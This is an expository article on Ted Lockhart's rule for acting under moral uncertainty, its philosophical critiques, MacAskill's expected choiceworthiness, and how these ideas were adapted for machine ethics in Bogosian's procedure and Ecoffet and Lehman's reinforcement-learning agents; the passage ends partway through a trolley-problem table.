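# Ted Lockhart's rule for moral uncertainty and its use in AI alignment research

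## Lockhart's rule and how it reached machine ethics

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that remains even when a person knows all the other facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

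Moral theories give conflicting answers to Alice's question. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being, counting everybody. Deontological theories judge an act, roughly, by whether it follows a set of rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) explain that a utilitarian might lie to save a life, while a deontologist with a rule against lying might tell the truth even if somebody dies as a result. Many deontological theories also treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent it, a distinction that utilitarians usually reject.

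Many people find both kinds of theory plausible but fully believe neither. Philosophers represent a person's degree of belief in a theory as a credence, a number from 0 to 1, and her credences in all the theories she considers add up to 1. She is hedging if she gives weight to several theories when she chooses, rather than following only one.

Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. A few philosophers, several of them writing about abortion, returned to the question late in the twentieth century. Sustained work began with Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty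 and Its Consequences* (2000), which applied decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to uncertainty about morality itself.

### From probable permissibility to expected rightness

Lockhart starts from the rule that you should do whatever you are most confident is morally permissible. Brian Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, shows how much follows from it. A diner may be fairly sure that eating sirloin is permissible, but if she is surer about the tofu curry, then under the rule she should have the tofu. Likewise, someone who is certain that a large gift to famine relief is permissible, and less than certain that keeping the money is, should give the money.

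Lockhart discusses abortion at length and accepts what the rule implies there. If a woman thinks abortion is probably permissible but has some doubt about it, and almost none about continuing the pregnancy, the rule requires her to decline the abortion, with a possible exception for extreme fetal deformity. She can reach this answer without settling the moral status of the fetus. This appeals to Lockhart because people who cannot agree on what is right might still agree on what to do given their doubts. He resists the conclusion that the rule requires everyone to give large amounts to charity. Some people, he argues, think it quite probable that large gifts to strangers are very wrong, because of what we owe to ourselves and those close to us, and the rule does not require them to give. The same argument can be made about abortion. A woman who suspects it would be wrong to have a child she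 cannot look after has moral doubts about both options, so the rule no longer clearly favors continuing the pregnancy.

The book then amends the rule in three ways. If rightness comes in degrees, one should maximize expected rightness, and not the probability of doing the right thing. If one cannot work out which act does that, one should choose the act that most probably does. And one should assess whole courses of action, not acts one at a time. The amendment for degrees is the one that matters most for what came later. An act's expected rightness is its degree of rightness under each theory, multiplied by the credence in that theory and summed:

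expected rightness of an act = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (rightness of the act under theory *i*)

Suppose a person has credence 0.7 in a theory T1 and 0.3 in a theory T2, and must choose between three options.

| Option | Score under T1 (credence 0.7) | Score under T2 (credence 0.3) | Probability of being the right option | Expected rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.83 |
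| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

A is the option most likely to be right. B falls short whichever theory is true, but only by a little, so it has the highest expected rightness.

A case in *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), the Oxford doctoral thesis from which later AI papers take their formulas, illustrates B's appeal. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: a human, Greg, and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving Greg the whole vial is worth 100 whether or not chimpanzees matter. (The thesis's table has 0 for the case where they do, evidently a slip, since in the text curing Greg is worth 100 for certain.) Giving it all to the chimpanzees is worth 0 if they don't matter and 200 if they do. If she splits it, Greg recovers almost completely and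 the chimpanzees partly, which is worth 99 or 199. Splitting is not the best option on either view, but its expected value is 149, against 100 for either alternative, so refusing to split would be reckless, like gambling with a patient's life.

### Putting rival theories on one scale

Susan's calculation works because both hypotheses put the same value on curing Greg, which gives them a common unit. Utilitarianism and a deontological theory share no such unit. Even a cardinal theory, which measures how much better one option is than another, does not fix a single scale for its scores. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the theory unchanged. The problem of comparability is whether the scores of two theories can be put on one scale. Without some answer to it, nobody can calculate expected rightness.

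MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the danger with two theories, each held with credence 0.5. One scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 90 and 100. If the scores are taken at face value, the third option wins with an expected score of 50, against 49.5 for the middle option, but only because the second theory uses larger numbers.

Lockhart's answer is the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, every theory's best option counts as equally right and every theory's worst as equally wrong. If a theory ranks all the options equally, they all count as maximally right under it. Applied to the two theories just described, the Principle shrinks the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10, and the middle option wins with 9 against 5 for each of the others. Lockhart foresaw the complaint that he had made the Principle up to rescue hedging. He defended it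 as a fair way for theories to compete, like an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

The comparison with voting also raises a problem. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that theories can have different amounts of rightness at stake in a situation, and that treating them as equal then misrepresents the situation. The problem is severe when there are only two options. If theories disagree about which is better, the Principle gives each theory's favourite a 1 and the other option a 0, so an option's expected rightness is the total credence of the theories that favour it. The amendment for degrees then changes nothing, which leaves Lockhart with his original rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has 49% credence that the animals of some species have moral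 standing, and can do something that would benefit a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. The Principle scores doing it at 0.51 and refraining at 0.49.

Sepielli's later article, *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), lists further faults. One is that the Principle makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available. In the table above, B beats A by 0.83 to 0.70. Removing C, which has the lowest expected rightness of the three, reverses this ranking. A is then best and B worst under T1, so they score 1 and 0, while under T2 they score 0 and 1. A now beats B by 0.7 to 0.3. The difference between their scores under T1 has grown from 0.2 to 1, though nothing about A, B or T1 has changed.

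Shifting comparisons of this kind can lead a person to make a sequence of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she believes in. Suppose she has chosen B with C available, and then faces a second choice between P and Q. P is better by 0.1 on T1's original scale, and Q is better by 2 on T2's. The Principle picks P, because T1 has the higher credence. B followed by P totals 0.9 on each theory's scale, whereas A followed by Q would have totalled 1 on T1's scale and 2 on T2's. Lockhart's amendment about courses of action helps only if she foresees both choices, in which case the Principle, applied to whole sequences, selects A followed by Q.

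Sepielli's remaining objection is that the rule is arbitrary, since it could equalize, say, the best and the average instead of the best and the worst. Appealing to fairness does not justify this choice, because a theory, unlike a person, can hardly be treated unfairly. Fixing each theory's best and worst across all conceivable situations would stop the comparisons from shifting, but classical utilitarianism has no best or worst possible outcome. MacAskill and colleagues give an example using theories that do. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion people forced to live in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which all wrong acts are about as bad as each other. Equal ranges make a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family,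 and she would still have to tell the truth if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

In its original form, confined to the situation at hand, the Principle does have one advantage, which is that it prevents fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence controls a decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Every theory's scores run from 0 to 1, so a theory with credence 0.01 can change an option's total by at most 0.01. Rules that take the size of the stakes at face value don't limit a theory's influence this way.

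### Whether moral doubt should guide action at all

Some philosophers think the whole calculation is a mistake, however one scales it. In his review, Weatherson imagines Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital. A fellow passenger on the subway convinces her that morality demands impersonal concern for the whole world, and that she should therefore visit the patient most in need of a visitor instead. At the hospital she cannot bring herself to do this and visits her friend, feeling a little guilty. Jane has broken Lockhart's rule, since she did not do what she thought most likely to be permissible. Yet if her new belief is false, she did the right thing, and did it because she cares about her friend.

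Lockhart would compare Jane to someone who stakes their life savings on a long shot and happens to win. Weatherson answers that the gambler does, and should, want to back the winner, whichever it turns out to be. Jane, he argues, should want to help her friend, but she need not want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He calls this more abstract desire a moral fetish, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Michael Smith.

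The case is persuasive partly because we know, as Jane does not, that the passenger was wrong. An example in MacAskill's thesis lacks that advantage. A diner likes the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She believes that animal welfare has no moral value but finds the opposite view plausible too. She loses nothing by choosing the risotto, whichever view is right, and it seems obvious that in some sense she ought to choose it, even if animals do not in fact matter. If so, moral doubt can affect what a person ought to do in at least some cases.

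Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, uses a claim about blame to argue that moral credences cannot have the role that Lockhart and others give them. If what a person should do depends on her moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view does as she should when she acts on it. A person who does as she should, given everything she believes, is not blameworthy. But holding a false moral view does not excuse acting on it. Harman does not try to establish this last premise, only to make it plausible. Her main target is the view that one should maximize expected moral value, which is close to Lockhart's expected rightness, and in a footnote she adapts the argument to his first rule. The argument applies to both because both require someone with credence 1 in a single theory to follow that theory.

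Harman's best case is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong, though he is 90% sure the speaker is mistaken. If the wrong is grave enough on the speaker's view, maximizing expected moral value requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue to drive, and that Sue could fairly resent him if he refused. On Harman's view, which she calls actualism, what Bob should do usually depends on his beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is actually true, not on his moral credences.

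Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies with a partial concession. He argues that the probabilities that matter are epistemic probabilities, the kind a speaker asserts in saying "there's a slight chance that P", rather than the agent's own credences. The epistemic probability that women have a "proper role" which rules out driving is about zero, so Bob's partial belief in the speech gives him no licence. Sepielli then explains why anyone needs such a rule. A person who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but does not know what that is, can only make her best try at it. "Follow the true theory" cannot tell her what her best try would be, because she does not know which theory is true.

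That second point is hard to answer, and Sepielli suspects that Harman herself weighs the chances when she is unsure about an important moral question. His handling of Bob is less satisfactory. Lockhart promised that people could act on the doubts they have, but Sepielli says that the figure of zero expresses his own credences, which therefore overrule Bob's. The difference may never show when a person deliberates alone, since she will use her own credences as her estimate anyway, but it does when one party sets the credences on which another will act.

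### MacAskill's revision

MacAskill kept Lockhart's weighted sum but changed most of the rest of the framework. His thesis replaces degrees of rightness with choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory favours an option when all reasons, including prudential ones, are considered. The new rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness. The larger change is that the thesis allows different procedures for different kinds of theory. Sepielli had already asked in a 2006 review how Lockhart's framework could represent theories that give some considerations absolute priority over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that Kant's ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it, without implying that murder is, say, ten times as wrong as lying.

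So in the thesis and the later book by MacAskill and colleagues, the method depends on what information the theories supply. If the theories are cardinal and comparable, one takes the weighted sum directly. If they are ordinal, meaning that they only rank the options, one uses the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option points for its place in each ranking. Lockhart designed the Principle of Equity for the remaining case, in which theories are cardinal but incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues accept his aim, which they call "equal say", but argue that his formula does not achieve it.

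They instead propose variance normalization, which subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Lockhart's formula uses only a theory's highest and lowest scores, whereas the standard deviation depends on every option's score. In Sophie's case, the absolutist theory gives nearly all acts its highest or lowest score, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range. Equalizing the standard deviations across theories therefore shrinks that range and removes most of the theory's influence on her decision.

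Two arguments, both resting on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt, answer the charge of arbitrariness better for variance normalization than Lockhart could for his own rule. The first starts from the fact that a theory that scores every option the same has no influence on any decision. A theory's influence can therefore be measured by how far its scores are from those of such a flat theory, and that distance is given by the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. If we start in complete ignorance of how credence will be divided among the theories, and then raise the credence in one of them by a tiny amount, the outcome improves as measured by that theory's scores. Only variance normalization makes this gain the same for every theory.

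For the three options in the table, variance normalization still ranks B first, with 0.50 to A's 0.23 and C's −0.73. If C is removed, the old problem returns. Any two unequal scores, however close, become +1 and −1 after normalization, so the option with more credence behind it wins regardless of the stakes. Measuring the spread across all possible options, not just the available ones, fixes this because small differences can then stay small. But there are infinitely many possible options, so calculating their variance requires first deciding how much weight to give each region of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there is a principled way to decide.

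Another approach replaces the sum with an imagined parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Nick Bostrom first suggested this approach, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it.

### What the AI papers cite

The idea entered AI research with Kyle Bogosian's 2017 proposal for morally uncertain machines, which Ecoffet and Lehman describe as the first discussion of the subject in AI. Bogosian cites Lockhart's book and three works by MacAskill, and his computation follows MacAskill.

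Ecoffet and Lehman, who trained software agents to act under moral uncertainty, cite Lockhart as one of two sources for the philosophical work they adapt, as an early contributor to a young field, and as one of the philosophers who tried to define a theory's fair share of influence. Their main text takes no formula from him. The definitions and the credence-weighted reward come from MacAskill's thesis, and the variance normalization comes from MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt. But they share Lockhart's aim. Their principle of proportional say, that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores, is close to what Lockhart said in defence of the Principle of Equity. MacAskill's "equal say" links the two.

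*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) no longer cites Lockhart. It cites MacAskill's thesis and the 2020 book, and treats maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the foundational proposal. The omission matters a little, because Lockhart's rule gives a different answer in the paper's central example. A firefighting robot can enter a room on the left or one on the right. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.99, scores them −1 and −2. A deontological theory, with credence 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. Lockhart's Principle of Equity would score the left room 0.99 and the right 0.01, and so send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues would reject this solution, since they assume that the two theories' scores already lie on one scale and that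 the gap between a 1 and a 10,000 is a real difference in what is at stake.

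## Bogosian's case for morally uncertain machines

In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Bogosian (2017) explains why a designer might give a machine credences in several moral theories instead of picking one. He discusses artificial moral agents, which are machines such as autonomous vehicles and weapons whose makers want some guarantee of ethically defensible behaviour. Some researchers had worked from the top down, writing a moral theory into the machine as explicit rules. One proposal used Kantian deontology, and another used preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they satisfy everyone's preferences. Others had worked from the bottom up, building systems that learn to tell moral from immoral behaviour without reference to any theory, for instance by imitating human intuitions.

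Bogosian argues that none of this work had dealt satisfactorily with the disagreement among moral philosophers. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), who later built a system on his proposal, identify two problems he sees in that disagreement. The practical problem is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics have trouble working together, and a joint project can turn into an ideological fight. The statistical problem is that, with so many theories in the field, whichever one a designer builds in is probably false. A survey of philosophers that Takeshita and colleagues cite found 32% support for consequentialism (the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their consequences), 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. If those shares were credences,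 even the most popular theory would have a 63% chance of being false.

Bogosian concludes that designers should make the machine itself uncertain, so that it gives some weight to each theory's judgments. His statistical argument is not enough to support this conclusion, because a false theory can still give the right answer in most cases, and a machine that follows the likeliest theory has a better chance of following the true one than a machine that follows any other. The argument also needs Lockhart's point that an option that falls slightly short on every theory can be a better bet than the option most likely to be right. The practical argument supports the conclusion without that point, because people who will never agree on a theory may still agree to give several theories some weight. Lockhart hoped for something similar in the debate over abortion.

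### The procedure in four steps

Bogosian's machine maximizes MacAskill's expected choiceworthiness, not Lockhart's expected rightness. Takeshita and colleagues restate the method in four steps.

The machine begins by merging all the cardinal theories whose scores are comparable. The merged theory's credence is the sum of their credences, and its scores are their credence-weighted averages:

merged score of an action = Σ (credence in theory *i* × score under theory *i*) ÷ Σ (credence in theory *i*)

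Next it turns each ordinal theory's ranking into numbers with a version of the Borda count:

Borda score of an action = (number of options ranked below it) − (number of options ranked above it)

In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill gives a simpler definition, in which an option's score is the number of options ranked below it. Subtracting the number ranked above it makes every theory's scores add up to zero, even when some options tie.

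The third step, variance normalization, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Cardinal theories that are not comparable with any other enter the procedure at this step. The machine measures the standard deviation over a "general set" of representative actions, which may include actions that are not currently available. Bogosian wants the machine to register whether the present choice is important by a theory's own standards, which requires comparing it with other choices.

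Finally, the machine multiplies each theory's normalized score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a machine must choose among options A, B and C and is uncertain among three moral theories. It has credence 0.3 in T1 and 0.2 in T2, which are cardinal and comparable. It has credence 0.5 in T3, which only ranks the options, with B first, C second and A last. To keep the arithmetic short, the three options also serve as the general set.

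| Option | T1 (0.3) | T2 (0.2) | T1 and T2 merged (0.5) | Borda score under T3 (0.5) | Merged score ÷ 0.864 | Borda score ÷ 1.633 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 6.94 | −1.22 | 2.86 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 2 | 6.48 | 1.22 | 3.85 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.63 | 0 | 2.31 |

For instance, A's merged score is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 6, and its total is 0.5 × 6.94 − 0.5 × 1.22 = 2.86. B wins because it has the highest total. MacAskill's version of the normalization also subtracts each theory's average, but that lowers all three totals by the same amount, and only the gaps between them matter.

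With only T1 and T2, A would narrowly beat B. T3 ranks A last, which changes the choice to B at any credence in T3 above about 0.16, provided T1 and T2 split the remaining credence in the same proportion.

### Choices hidden in the arithmetic

T1 and T2 disagree strongly, so merging them cancels most of what each contributes. Each has a standard deviation of about 4.1, but the merged scores have one of only 0.86, and dividing by that smaller number magnifies the small preference that remains. If the machine normalized T1 and T2 separately, B would still win, but C would take second place from A, with a score of 0.49 to A's 0.12. A larger general set would weaken this effect if it included actions on which T1 and T2 agree, but somebody would have to decide which actions are representative. Takeshita and colleagues found that too difficult and used the available options instead, which brings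 back the problem that Lockhart's Principle of Equity had with two-option choices.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count's result depends on how one counts the options. Suppose a care robot must either keep a patient's secret or tell the family. An ordinal theory with credence 0.6 ranks silence first, and another with credence 0.4 ranks telling first. Silence wins, by 0.2 to −0.2. If telling by phone and telling by letter count as separate options, and both theories rank the phone call slightly above the letter, the result changes. Silence scores 2 under the first theory and −2 under the second, for a credence-weighted total of 0.4, while the phone call scores 0 and 2, for a total of 0.8. The robot now phones the family, only because telling was split into two options. Normalization does not help, because both theories' scores have the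 same spread.

MacAskill's remedy is to measure how much of the space of options each option takes up, but Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would stop irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. Tarsney recommends a method from the Condorcet family, which compares options two at a time. Such a method would favor keeping the secret, since silence has a credence of 0.6 in its favor when compared with either way of telling.

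Someone also has to write each theory in a form that a machine can use. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda voting on answers from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They wrote three versions of utilitarianism, which count all lives saved, only human lives, or years of human life. They assumed a life expectancy of 85 for the third version and set children's age at 10 and older people's at 60. One child then outweighs two older people, by 75 years to 50, whereas the version that counts human lives favours the older pair. The version that counts all lives would save two dogs over one person. Kuilman and colleagues found that Borda voting worked well on average but that the results depended heavily on how they formulated the principles.

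### Where the credences come from

A machine's credences in moral theories must come from people, because the machine has no moral convictions. Bogosian suggests several sources, including the share of philosophers who endorse each theory.

Asking experts has some merit. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, points out that if finding the true moral theory is like finding the true theory of physics, a vote among everyone affected may only produce a "folk morality", as inaccurate as folk physics. But a survey share is not quite a credence, because a philosopher who barely prefers deontology adds as much to its share as one who is certain of it. The categories are also broad. The 32% for consequentialism covers many theories besides utilitarianism, and the survey doesn't show how to divide it among them.

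A more basic objection is that people who disagree about moral theories will also disagree about what credence to give each theory, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. According to *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge's introduction to the journal issue that carried Bogosian's article, he replies that some errors will occur but there is no alternative.

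Bogosian could have added that disagreement about credences often matters less than disagreement about theories, because many different credences lead to the same action. In the worked example, someone with credence 0.2 in T3 and someone with credence 0.9 would both choose B, as long as they agreed on the relative credences of T1 and T2. This does not help when a small change in credence alters the choice, and it does not settle who picks the general set. But it means a machine can act acceptably to people on several sides even if the regress is unresolved.

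Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, object to keeping the credences fixed. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room holds scarce insulin that could treat dozens of patients, and the other holds one unconscious patient. The robot's utilitarian calculation favours the insulin but depends on a hurried forecast that the blockade will last. A rule to go where somebody is in immediate danger requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the insulin room, and leave it unchanged for the other room.

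Szabo and Modgil show that if credences vary by action, one action can score lower than another even though every theory ranks it higher. Suppose utilitarianism scores two actions 10 and 9, and deontology scores them 2 and 1. With equal credences, the first action wins by 6 to 5. If, for the first action alone, the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.1 and the credence in deontology rises to 0.9, that action's total drops to 2.8 and it loses. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox in statistics, where a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole. But it looks more like a reason to handle the problem without varying credences by action. Doubt about the blockade is doubt about a fact, and a utilitarian can already account for it by multiplying the insulin's benefit by the chance that the blockade lasts.

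### What the journal's editors objected to

Boddington and colleagues question the framework's assumption that there is a correct moral theory, that everyone is looking for it, and that each existing theory has some probability of being it. This treats ethics much like science, a comparison many moral theorists would reject. They also note that Bogosian asks whether ways of deciding between theories are fair. Fairness is a contested moral idea, and a fair procedure for deciding between the supporters of rival theories looks to them like politics rather than a search for the best moral answer.

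Robinson gives a case in which Emma thinks that she and Fred must give their vacation money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. On what Robinson calls an epistemic solution, a machine treats the disagreement as evidence about what is true. If it gives each view a probability of 0.5, it might tell them to donate, since neglecting a real obligation would be very bad and donating needlessly only mildly bad. On a compromise solution, the machine looks for an outcome that both can accept, perhaps donating half the money. Robinson classes Bogosian's proposal as epistemic and quotes him on the need to "assume that there is a correct moral theory which we are searching for".

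His procedure is less consistent than that. Its third step is meant to give the theories equal voting power, which is an odd way to treat hypotheses. Nobody who is unsure between two theories in physics adjusts them to have equal influence. The best defence is that the scores of incomparable theories have no common scale, so an equal spread is the most neutral assumption available. This may well be right, but the totals still partly express a decision about how to treat rival views, and the editors are justified in asking who made it. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, drop the search for truth and redefine credence as the share of the population that adheres to a theory.

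The editors add that a method this mathematical will suit consequentialists, who are more willing to compromise than people who believe in absolute prohibitions. The worked example supports this. Suppose T3 ranks A last because A means killing an innocent person, which T3 forbids whatever the benefits. The Borda count gives A a score of −2, the same score it would get if T3 rated it only slightly worse than C. If B became unavailable and the general set stayed the same, the machine would choose A over C, although half its credence is in a theory that forbids A absolutely. One could treat T3 as cardinal and give A a very large negative score, but dividing by the standard deviation would shrink it again.

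Finally, they answer the claim that there is no alternative by pointing to a familiar one, which is to always keep a human in the loop, so that a person takes part in the machine's decisions. Robinson, who is not responding to them, gives the usual objection that never letting machines decide contested moral questions would sacrifice most of the benefits people hope for, including speed. When a car is about to crash, for example, there is no time to consult anyone. But many other decisions can wait, and for those the regress is not a reason to let the machine decide alone.

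### An early test

Takeshita and colleagues applied the procedure to written moral judgments in 2023. They used the ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the dataset as more than 130,000 scenarios covering justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of a language model called DeBERTa-v3, one each on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue examples. The model is now long outdated and was modest even then, because they lacked the computing power to train larger ones.

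The utilitarian model scored actions directly. The deontological model scored each action by estimating the probability that it was permissible for a human being. The virtue model matched each action to the closest of 695 character traits and scored it by how positive or negative the word for that trait was. All three models received the same weight because the survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for the three theories.

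The researchers then tested the models on short items from the commonsense part of the dataset. They had not trained any of the models on this part, but they had used 1,000 of its training examples to set the utilitarian model's cut-off between right and wrong.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
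| All three, by maximizing expected choiceworthiness | 82.3% |

The combined system did better than any single model, but this is weak evidence for moral hedging, because combining several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy whatever the task. If these three made their errors independently, a simple majority vote would reach about 84%. The test also measured accuracy against commonsense morality, although Takeshita and colleagues had turned to moral theories partly because commonsense morality may be mistaken. It included no moral dilemmas, where theories conflict most and hedging should matter.

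The labels also reflected the theories only loosely. Crowdworkers with no special training had written the dataset, and for the utilitarian part they judged only the well-being of the person in the sentence rather than that of everyone affected.

In a second experiment, three doctoral students in philosophy compared the system with Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. The students looked at 20 pairs of actions and found four impossible to judge without more context. On the remaining 16, the system matched their judgments 14 times and Delphi 13 times. With two options, equal weights and the available options as the general set, Bogosian's procedure reduces to a majority vote among the three models, apart from ties, so this comparison barely tested the procedure.

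The students' comments are more informative than their scores. One student said the combined system would better help a non-expert think through a moral question, because consulting several positions seemed more plausible, and the other two said neither system would. All three said neither would help an expert. They complained that neither system gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected that showing each theory's verdict alongside the total would serve as a kind of explanation, but they accepted that it had not. Knowing that the utilitarian model ranks an action higher does not tell anyone why the action produces more well-being.

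A later study, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), uses items drawn from ETHICS to check separately whether people and language models agree on a moral judgment and on the grounds for it. *MET* (2026) prompts a language model to select from a menu of approaches to moral uncertainty, which includes reasoning within one framework, following the most probable theory, avoiding the worst outcome, and maximizing expected value. The last of these takes up one line in the prompt and four steps in Bogosian's procedure.

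## Reinforcement learning with competing moral theories

Bogosian's procedure chooses a single action from a list, but a robot or self-driving car makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects which decisions it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman addressed moral uncertainty in such sequences of decisions using reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error.

At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to the move. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Many agents do this by learning a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total future reward they can expect after taking that action.

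Ecoffet and Lehman remove the reward function and put one choiceworthiness function per theory in its place. Each theory then has its own Q-values:

Q_i(s, a) = expected sum of theory *i*'s future choiceworthiness after action *a* in state *s*, if the agent then follows its actual policy

The designer sets the credences, perhaps from a survey of the people affected, and they stay fixed while the agent acts.

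In MacAskill's framework, a person chooses directly among options that correspond to possible worlds. A reinforcement-learning agent can choose only its next small step. Its later steps will follow a policy that compromises among the theories, so a step's value under one theory depends partly on how the other theories influence what the agent does afterwards. Lockhart told people to assess whole courses of action, but he did not need to work out how a course of action emerges from many separate compromises.

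### Why a weighted sum is not enough

The simplest approach is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, using the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores as an ordinary reward. Like Bogosian, Ecoffet and Lehman do this for comparable theories. They use a version of the trolley problem on a small grid to show what goes wrong when theories are not comparable. A runaway trolley moves one square at a time towards X people. If the agent reaches the switch before the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead.

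| | Switch (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −10 | 0 |

Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, and deontology counts only harm that the agent actively causes. The two deontological rows describe the same theory on different scales: the first scores such harm −1 and the second −10. Suppose there are five people on the track and utilitarianism has credence 0.6. With the first version of deontology, switching has an expected score of −1 and doing nothing −3, so the agent switches. With the second, switching has an expected score of −4.6, so the agent lets the trolley hit all five. The change of scale alone raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching from 0.2 to about 0.71.

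Proportional say is meant to rule this out by making a theory's influence depend only on its credence. Lockhart compared his Principle of Equity to an election, and Ecoffet and Lehman take that comparison more literally. They treat a theory's credence as its share of an imagined electorate, give every voter the same budget, and charge everyone the same price for votes. They then test two ways of running the election.

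### Nash voting

In Nash voting, a separate sub-agent represents each theory and learns to cast votes that maximize choiceworthiness by that theory's standards. At every step it can vote any amount for or against each action, but the size of its votes is deducted from a budget that has to last the whole episode. The agent multiplies each sub-agent's votes by its credence in the corresponding theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

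In an example from the slides for Ecoffet and Lehman's conference talk, theory 1 has credence 0.2 and a remaining budget of 3.5, and theory 2 has credence 0.8 and a remaining budget of 2.1. Theory 1's sub-agent votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its budget. Theory 2's sub-agent votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. The sub-agents have 0.5 and 0.6 left for the next step.

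Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Training aims for this equilibrium among the sub-agents, so they learn to vote tactically. In the single trolley problem, this makes the result insensitive to stakes. Leftover votes are worthless, so each sub-agent uses all its votes on its favourite action, and the theory with the higher credence wins whether there are two people on the track or a hundred. When Ecoffet and Lehman made the agent face two trolley problems in one episode, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the sub-agents learned to save some votes if the first had low stakes. This made the first decision somewhat sensitive to stakes.

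A second experiment adds the option of pushing a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. The side track now holds two people.

| | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

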